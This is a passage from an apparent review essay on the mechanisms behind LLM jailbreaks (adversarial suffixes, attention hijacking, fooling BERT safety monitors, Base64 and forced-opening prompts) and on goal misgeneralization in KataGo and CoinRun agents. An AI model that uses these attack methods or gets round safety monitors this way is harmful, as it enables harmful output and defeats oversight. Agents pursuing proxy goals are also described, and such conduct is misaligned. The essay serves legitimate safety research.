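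Later work has also cast doubt on whether a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and found that they differ. But the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other, and pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. So a single direction is a reasonable but incomplete summary of how a model refuses harmful requests.

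### Which suffixes work on which requests

Arditi and colleagues tested how a suffix affects the refusal direction by adding one that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, to 128 harmful requests. Since adding any text might have some effect, they also tested random strings of the same length. The activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction when random strings were added, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

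One suffix on one small model is weak evidence. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but much larger experiment in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using four open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they computed 100 suffixes by restarting the search from different random states. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched those of human raters in 98.65% of the cases they checked.

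Three of their measurements use the refusal direction. One is how strongly a request activates the direction without any suffix. Another is the "push" of a suffix, meaning how far it moves the activations back along the direction:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle a_i, v\rangle - \langle a_{ij}, v\rangle$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the list of activations for request $i$ alone, $a_{ij}$ is the list for the same request with suffix $j$, and $v$ is the refusal direction. The angle brackets measure how much of $v$ a list contains. The last measurement is the size of the change in directions perpendicular to $v$.

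Suffixes transferred more often to requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly before the suffix was added. They also transferred more often when they pushed the model's activations strongly away from that direction. Changes perpendicular to it mattered less, and how much they mattered varied between models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others.

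Ball and colleagues also tested whether a suffix is more likely to transfer to a request that resembles the original in meaning. Similarity had a statistically reliable effect in all four models, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success (a marginal R-squared of 0.048), and almost none in Vicuna. Adding the identity of the request and the suffix raised the share explained to between 61% and 79%. In Qwen, when the researchers measured similarity with the model's own activations, the odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation of similarity, while in Vicuna they rose by about 6%.

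If suffixes worked by disguising a particular subject, so that a request about break-ins looked like one about locksmithing, they should transfer mainly to requests about similar subjects. The weak effect of similarity counts against this version of the misreading hypothesis. But a suffix might instead make a request on any subject look harmless. We would expect Ball and colleagues' results in that case, and also under the failed-refusal hypothesis. It is also not very surprising that successful suffixes push away from the refusal direction, because researchers chose that direction for its control over refusal.

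### How a suffix crowds out the request

Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads (small units that each draw information from particular earlier tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. These heads normally draw on the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. Random strings didn't have this effect.

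In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows into the last marker tokens before the reply, mainly in a small model, Gemma2-2B. The suffix dominated this flow, and the request itself contributed almost nothing. When the researchers cut the connection from the suffix to the markers, the model refused again, so this flow is part of what makes the jailbreak work.

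*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects this with a known feature of language models called attention sinks. These are tokens, such as punctuation and the marker that opens a text, that receive far more attention from later tokens than their content would justify. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too, and their effects add up from layer to layer until little of the refusal direction remains. Weakening the sinks' influence reduced attack success by up to 84%.

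The reply is still about the harmful request, so the model must still have some information about it. As the model generates each token, it can attend to the request directly. The suffix seems to block the request's influence on a few tokens just before the reply, where the model would normally begin to form a refusal. The activations at those tokens look typical of a harmless request, so someone who examined only them might conclude that the model had classified the request as harmless. To test this, researchers need to measure whether the model represents the request as harmful separately from whether it refuses.

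### Attacks on classifiers that only judge text

Companies often place a separate program, called a safety classifier or monitor, in front of a chatbot to label requests as safe or unsafe. A 2026 workshop paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, examined how suffixes generated with Zou and colleagues' search fool four classifiers of the BERT family, an older type of language model used mostly to label text. The researchers copied activations from one run of a network into another run to find which parts of the network caused the wrong label.

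The same two stages occurred in all four classifiers. A signal forms in a few early-layer neurons at the positions of the suffix, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text. Independent searches repeatedly led to the same small set of neurons, and the researchers could identify the patterns those neurons respond to, which they call non-robust features. These patterns also affected safety monitors about ten times as large as the classifiers.

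If an attack merely exploited random quirks, we wouldn't expect it to find the same interpretable neurons repeatedly. But this recurrence alone doesn't show that the neurons help classify ordinary text, as non-robust features must in the strict sense of the term. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) make that more plausible in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*. They found that current safety classifiers rely heavily on keywords that happened to correlate with the labels in training, and do much worse when the keywords are distributed differently. They didn't examine suffixes, and nobody has yet shown that the keywords and the neurons belong to the same shortcuts.

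Like GoogLeNet, these classifiers have no goals, yet the same kind of search finds the same kind of string to defeat them. We should therefore expect suffixes to work on a network that learned shortcuts, whether or not it has hidden aims. But attacks on classifiers can't show whether a suffix makes a language model misread a request or only stops it from refusing, because a classifier outputs nothing except its judgment of the text.

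### Separate signals for harm and for refusal

A chatbot has to reply to a text as well as judge it, so it could in principle detect harm in one place and decide how to reply in another. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that computed the poem and list suffixes, tested for this separation in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They first deleted the marker tokens that normally follow the user's text. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2, though the requests were unchanged. Refusal apparently depends in part on what the models compute at the markers.

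The researchers then compared the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's text and the last marker. The models' mistakes were the informative cases. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, a harmless finance question that contains a violent word. The activations for such questions resembled those for other harmless requests at the last token of the user's text, but resembled those for refused requests at the last marker. Harmful requests that the models answered by mistake showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse.

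Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position, using the same difference of averages as for the refusal direction. In Llama-2, the two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, but it was much less effective in the other two models. A signal of harm can evidently lead to refusal, but it isn't always enough.

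To separate the two directions more clearly, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally replied "No". When the researchers pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, it switched to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, pushing against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but pushing against the refusal direction did not.

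This suggests that the refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely without changing the model's assessment of the request. If so, the Gemma model probably called yoga dangerous because it had already begun to refuse. The test is imperfect, since a push towards the word "No" could hide a simultaneous rise in the harm signal. The researchers also applied the two directions to different tokens, because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they applied it only to the request. That weak effect also suggests that the directions have different functions.

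### Whether the signal of harm survives a suffix

With a separate measure of harm, the misreading and failed-refusal hypotheses make opposite predictions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues score each request by whether its activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or to the average for harmless ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

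Here $h^l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at the last token of the user's text, the two $\mu^l$ are the averages, and $L$ is the number of layers. A positive score counts as harmful. The researchers call the score the model's "belief", but that word implies more than the score measures.

The table gives the percentage of prompts with a positive score. The first three columns cover jailbreaks that had succeeded on the given model. Persuasion means rewording the request as, for example, an educational exercise, and a template is a ready-made role-play text with the request inserted. The last column covers safe messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so positive scores there are false alarms.

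| Model | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Safe messages (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 19.9 |

In all three models, the signal of harm nearly always remained after the suffix was added, even though the model answered the request. The result for Llama-2 is weaker evidence, because the score also counted almost two thirds of safe messages as harmful. In the other two models, the score tended to miss harm instead. It missed about two thirds of the unsafe messages in ToxicChat but caught at least 91% of the requests with suffixes.

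Of the requests that the models answered without any attack, only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2 had a positive score. These ordinary lapses may therefore involve a failure to detect harm more often than suffix attacks do.

Whether a suffix can change the measured signal of harm depends on where researchers measure it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a different attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The signal of harm in the request stayed fully intact, but the paper explains that it had to, because words added later can't change activations at an earlier token. The same would be true of a suffix if researchers measured harm at the end of the original request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues measured it at the end of the user's text, and their printed example treats the request and the suffix as one text. The suffix would then have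 come before the measurement and could have lowered the score.

Jumbled text may simply score as harmful, whatever request it accompanies. A good control would be to attach the same suffixes to harmless requests. If those also scored as harmful, the high figures for suffixes would mostly reflect the suffixes themselves rather than the requests.

Independent evidence for the same view comes from a 2023 paper on representation engineering, also led by Zou. According to Arditi and colleagues, that paper found that suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness, in contrast to their own finding that a suffix strongly suppresses the refusal direction. The two findings are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals, and together they are what the failed-refusal hypothesis predicts.

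### Where the comparison with images breaks down

GoogLeNet's only judgment of a picture is the label it assigns, so when it labels the panda "gibbon", mislabeling the picture and misperceiving it are the same event. In a chatbot, the suffix apparently leaves the judgment of the request largely intact and interferes with what normally follows from that judgment. If so, explaining the attack as misperception, which works well for images, would miss the suffix's main effect.

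This need not mean that the model knows the rule and breaks it, as some people think, because a signal can be present in a system without influencing what the system does next. A car's sensor may register low oil pressure while the engine keeps running, because nothing connects the sensor to the ignition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues deliberately produced something similar by training models on up to 400 examples in which a harmful request received an answer. The models then answered new harmful requests too, but their internal signal of harm hardly changed, since the training only had to change their replies.

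So the idea of a fragile signal may still apply to suffixes, but the fragile part would be the link between harm and refusal, which a suffix disrupts. That link seems to depend on the information that a few tokens just before the reply draw on, and a string placed next to them can easily interfere. Safety training rewarded refusals on requests where nothing interfered with the link, so it put little pressure on the model to develop a sturdier one.

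This account doesn't extend to every jailbreak. Persuasion often lowered the signal of harm, as the table shows, so the comparison with misperceived images fits better there. *HARC* (2026) found a different pattern in each of three attacks that use no suffix. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, suppressed refusal but left the signal of harm intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, removed the signal of harm even though the signal to refuse was active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals. With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it.

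*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The probes were accurate for the attack methods in their training data but poor for new ones. An explanation that fits suffixes may therefore be wrong for other attacks, including some that matter more in practice.

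### Signs of a different aim

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing evidence for the changed-aim hypothesis in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write matched pairs of stories on 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as genuinely pursuing a goal and merely exploiting the reward system. For each pair of concepts, they found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on one kind of story from its average on the other, much as Arditi and colleagues had done with requests. They then added suffixes to harmful requests and checked along which of these directions the activations changed most at the last token before the reply.

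In models with 8 to 9 billion weights, including the fairly recent Qwen3-8B, the suffixes moved the activations towards concepts that the researchers had labeled "harmful-content generation", "secret disclosure", "preference-model gaming" and "proxy objectives", the last two of which sound like aims. Pushing the activations back made the attacks less effective. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful the answers were, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, while a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it to 0.377. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and to 0.332 with the random push.

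The shift towards "harmful-content generation" is easy to explain under any of the three hypotheses, because the activations just before a reply carry information about the coming words, and the model was about to produce harmful content. The more suggestive labels need careful interpretation. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their concepts for their relevance to AI safety, so the concepts that change most will tend to have safety-related names, whatever a suffix does to the activations. The researchers also warn that a strong reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction, and that nobody should treat a single reading as proof of a specific mechanism.

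Even an accurate reading would describe the model's state only at one moment before one reply, which is too little to establish a goal. If a suffix gave a model a harmful aim, the model should also act on that aim when the suffix is added to a harmless task, for instance by slipping faulty advice into an answer about cooking. Zhao and Li's team added suffixes to harmless requests, and these changed some answers, but the changes they describe were in style and format.

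The evidence on suffixes only modestly favors failed refusal over misreading, because the most direct measurements come from three models and lack a control for jumbled text. The changed-aim hypothesis has little support so far, partly because suitable experiments are lacking. It is the hardest of the three hypotheses to test with a single reading of the activations.

These findings come from open models that are small by current standards and mostly old. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion weights, but they examined a suffix only in one with 1.8 billion. The other studies examined suffixes in chat models with 1 to 13 billion weights, several of which date from 2023 or 2024. Zhao, Huang and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for larger models. Many newer models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could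 matter a good deal. A signal of harm would have more opportunities to affect the reply, and the tokens just before the reply would no longer be the tokens just after the suffix.

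## Two game-playing agents whose training objectives are known

Goals are hard to study in chatbots, partly because nobody can state exactly what their training rewarded. Game-playing agents are simpler. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, a program gives the outcome a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward usually follows a simple rule, such as a point for a win, so researchers can compare what an agent does with what its training favoured.

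KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. An agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun runs past the coin when someone moves it. Both do badly at what they were trained to do, but KataGo's losses look like an exploited weakness, while the CoinRun agent seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

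In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. One part of its network proposes moves, another estimates the probability of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

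In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't access its weights or compute gradients. The adversary started with random weights and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

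Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had been trained on. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it then played. The researchers then repeated the attack on KataGo with the new rule in place and found a different strategy. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it, which is why they call it the cyclic adversary.

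The cyclic adversary played the original KataGo, which lacked the rule, and won all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search and 97.3% when it used 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

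The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used the same strategy to win over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The weakness is therefore not specific to one set of weights, unlike the bugs that Nakkiran built into pictures.

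### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and the adversary started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences.

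| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
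| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a different network design | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. The resulting version of KataGo was harder to attack. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But each defence worked much better against the attacks it had been trained on than against new ones, even when a person would hardly notice the difference.

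KataGo's developer had suggested that the network uses a local rule to evaluate whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may learn a way of evaluating groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form a ring.

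### KataGo's losses as evidence about its goal

KataGo has a goal by the definition used here, because it steers towards winning and finds new ways to win when its opponent's moves block old ones. The question is whether a secret aim of losing explains its losses to the adversary any better than a misjudgment of certain positions does.

Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning during these games. For most of a game, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. We would expect this if KataGo misjudged the position. Since its search uses these estimates to choose moves, the misjudgment also explains why it plays on without protecting the ring.

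Giving KataGo more search also tests whether it aimed to win or to lose. A program that aimed to lose could use the extra look-ahead to lose more reliably, while one that aimed to win would use it to spot the danger. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% without search to 72% at ten million visits, so KataGo used the extra search to avoid losing, though it still lost most games. A program that aimed to lose would also have no reason to beat professionals while losing to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

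### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin at random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) also shows a CoinRun agent jumping over a coin in the middle of the level and continuing to the right.

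The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a capability failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck in an unfamiliar level. The reward was also correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin, not for reaching the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this agent to explain how a system can generalize incorrectly from its training.

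An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, because they lie in its path. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicted, even when it had encountered coins only at the end of a level, so it may have been slightly attracted to them. But the standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) also did 3.63% better than expected, and the paper suggests that skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could account for the whole difference.

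When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often in the test, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was, and it kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large region.

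Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose that returns (total rewards, with later ones discounted) run from 0 to 1, and that following the proxy costs the agent something in only a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly is then as good as the best possible agent in all the others, so on average

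$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{proxy}} \le \alpha$$

where $V$ is the average return. If the proxy fails in 1% of levels and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible return, an agent that ignores the cheese can pass. The result shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2% of levels evidently gave training enough to work with.

Their remedy is to have another program choose the training levels, looking for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program can move the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to go to the cheese. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, but didn't always prevent it.

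### Three differences between the failures

Wang and colleagues spent over 2,000 days of processor time optimizing an opponent against KataGo. The CoinRun researchers knew which regularity they were breaking, but they placed the coins at random instead of searching for levels that would defeat the agent. Their result therefore describes what the agent usually does when the coin is no longer at the end of the level, whereas the 97% figure for KataGo describes games against one opponent built to beat it. An optimized input can still expose a wrong goal, as happens when the level-choosing program moves the cheese, so knowing that a search was used isn't enough to tell which kind of failure has occurred.

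The two agents differ more clearly in whether they stayed competent when they failed. KataGo lost because it badly misjudged something it normally judges well, and it made blunders that a human player would avoid. The CoinRun agent still had to use its skills, since it couldn't have reached the end without getting past the obstacles.

The CoinRun agent's failures are much better evidence of a goal than KataGo's. The CoinRun agent went to the same place in level after level, although the layouts differed and it wasn't rewarded for going there. KataGo's failures all ended in a loss, but the attackers had selected for losses, and the mistakes themselves had little in common. Depending on the adversary, KataGo passed too early, let a ring of stones die or gave stones away.

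### How a proxy feature becomes a goal

The CoinRun agent's goal grew out of a feature, so we can't neatly attribute KataGo's failure to a faulty feature and the agent's to a faulty goal. In training, being at the far right predicted the reward perfectly, much as a faint texture predicts the label "cat". Moving the coin broke this correlation. Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance and cite Ilyas and colleagues' paper as an example of how hard it is to separate capability failures from goal failures in classifiers.

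The agent learned two different proxies. Its actor chooses the moves, and its critic estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that affected these estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent wanted to reach the wall.

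To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time went straight through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The researchers describe the actor's target as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Identifying a feature in one part of a system can therefore give the wrong answer about the goal of the system as a whole.

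An agent's output, unlike a classifier's label, changes what it sees next, so the agent can act to bring about the pattern that went with reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, keeps moving until it is at the far right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a related distinction between goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning in classifiers. In their account, the agent's shortcut lies in the reward it seems to pursue, not merely in a rule for choosing outputs.

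Explaining an agent's behavior by the features it relies on therefore doesn't rule out a misdirected goal. "The agent relied on position because position predicted reward" and "the agent was trying to get to the right" are both reasonable descriptions of the CoinRun agent, and the first explains how the second came about. The same holds for any system that acts over many steps, so showing that such a system relied on a shortcut doesn't settle whether it also pursues that shortcut as a goal.

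KataGo chooses moves that lead to positions its network rates as winning, so one could call a high rating its real goal, one that usually coincides with winning. That would make it more like the CoinRun agent. The results with extra search weaken this comparison, because once KataGo looks far enough ahead to find the capture, its rating of the position drops and it can choose another move. The CoinRun agent makes no such correction, even when the coin is visible.

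### One goal, several goals or none

The agent's runs in CoinRun's original levels fit several goals equally well, such as going right, reaching the wall and reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and their test with a permeable wall distinguished between only two of them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem is general. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these can be specified in endlessly finer detail. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be considered objective.

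This is a good reason not to speak of the agent's one true goal. But some of the competing descriptions predict its behavior better than others. "Collect the coin" had already failed, and "go right" predicted what happened at the permeable wall while "reach the wall" didn't. The exact definition of "right" hardly matters for judging whether the agent will pick up a coin in a new level.

A more radical objection is that the agent has no goal, only a habit of pressing "right" and jumping when something is in the way. The CoinRun results don't easily rule this out, because the habit would produce much the same runs. The maze is better evidence because the way to the top right corner often leads away from it for a while. A mouse with a habit of moving up and right would get stuck, but the trained mouse reached the corner in mazes it hadn't seen before. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving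 Policy Network* (2023) adds evidence from inside a network of this kind. Adding a particular set of numbers to the network's activations often drew the mouse to the extreme top right corner when it would otherwise have settled elsewhere. If an edit can change where the mouse goes without stopping it from finding its way, the network's destination seems to be partly separate from its navigation.

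Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. For a recorded path $\tau$, they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if an agent pursuing some reward $R$ produced it, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward and each rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two on average, so the test is a likelihood ratio.

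They applied it only to paths they had constructed themselves on a simple grid, because the calculation becomes unmanageable in larger environments. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. One that wandered at random until it met a memorized route got 0.0674. But the devices in this comparison could react only to the type of square they were facing. A device that also registered its position could have followed the first path without pursuing a goal, so the result depends partly on which devices are included. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also never specifies how low the reward has to be.

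The choice of which rewards to consider matters just as much. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that any behaviour maximizes some reward made to fit it, such as a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. A goal explains behaviour only if it is simpler than a list of the agent's actions and also predicts new ones.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this kind of economy on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in small mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose. If an agent's choices came from stable preferences, one score per object should predict them. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the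 favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The agents' preferences depended on features of the training objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although colour had mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where a mouse trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that agents trained on a second object kept valuing features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. An agent's latest training objective may therefore be a poor guide to what it will pursue in a new maze, even when that objective is known exactly.

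## The dispute over whether jailbreaks show misaligned goals

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* gives the fullest argument that jailbreaks show misaligned goals. Jérémy Andréoletti published it on the forum LessWrong on 16 February 2026, according to the site's index page *Jailbreaking (AIs)*.

Andréoletti argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models tend to adopt ordinary human values because their training text is full of them. He reasons that if this view were correct, the rule against helping people cause obvious serious harm should be among the easiest for a model to learn. He treats jailbreaks as a test of this prediction.

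### The argument for inner misalignment

A model is "inner misaligned" if its developers rewarded the right behavior but the model came to pursue something else, which departs from the intended behavior when conditions change. Andréoletti considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, so that nobody can dispute what the right reply would be. His argument has five premises:

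1. The rule is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced in safety training.
2. The training signal was correct. Nobody rated a nerve-agent recipe as a good reply, so the fault doesn't lie in what the developers rewarded.
3. The model knows that such requests are wrong, apparently even while it is answering them.
4. Companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to solve the problem.
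5. Refusal still fails when someone puts the request into Zulu, the past tense or a simple code, and people jailbreak new models within days of their release.

He concludes that safety training gave the model narrow proxies for the rule, and he calls this both goal misgeneralization and a textbook case of inner misalignment.

The premises support the claim about narrow proxies well. As Andréoletti points out, a person who understood the rule would still apply it to a request in Zulu. The lapses also count against confident versions of alignment by default. The premises give weaker support for the step from a proxy to a goal. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level, so researchers could say what it was pursuing instead of the coin. Andréoletti doesn't say what a jailbroken chatbot is pursuing. The best candidate is probably "answer whatever the user asks", since much of a chatbot's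 training rewards helpful answers. That goal would be mildly misaligned, but the harm would still have to come from the user.

In a footnote, Andréoletti anticipates the reply that jailbreaks show only a lack of adversarial robustness. He rejects it because the models "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". This assumes that an attack on robustness must prevent the model from recognizing what it is being asked. But a model may "know" a rule only in the sense that it can state the rule or that its activations register harm. If a suffix breaks the link between that signal and refusal, as the experiments suggest, that is also a robustness failure. We would say that a person "broke" a rule only if the rule was guiding them and they chose something else over it, and a jailbroken reply doesn't show that the model did this.

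According to another footnote, if developers finally stopped jailbreaks, this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken years of trial and error. That seems right, but it also shows that much of the argument is about how hard models are to train, and a rule can be hard to instil even in a model that has no competing goal.

### Two ways safety training can fail

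Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had already proposed an explanation for such lapses, which they divide into mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalization occurs because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it was never trained to refuse. For example, large models learn in pre-training to read Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but their safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read Base64 well enough to answer about a third of the harmful requests written in it. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mainly because it couldn't make sense of them.

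A prompt creates competing objectives when it sets a model's safety training against the rest of its training. For instance, an attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and developers train models to follow harmless instructions. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes to produce the same kind of opening, though the suffixes usually contain no readable instruction.

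Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the companies' safety tests and labeled the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Instruction to open with enthusiastic agreement | 22 | 0 |
| Instruction to open with "Hello!" | 6 | 0 |
| Rules that forbid the usual wording of refusals | 25 | 16 |
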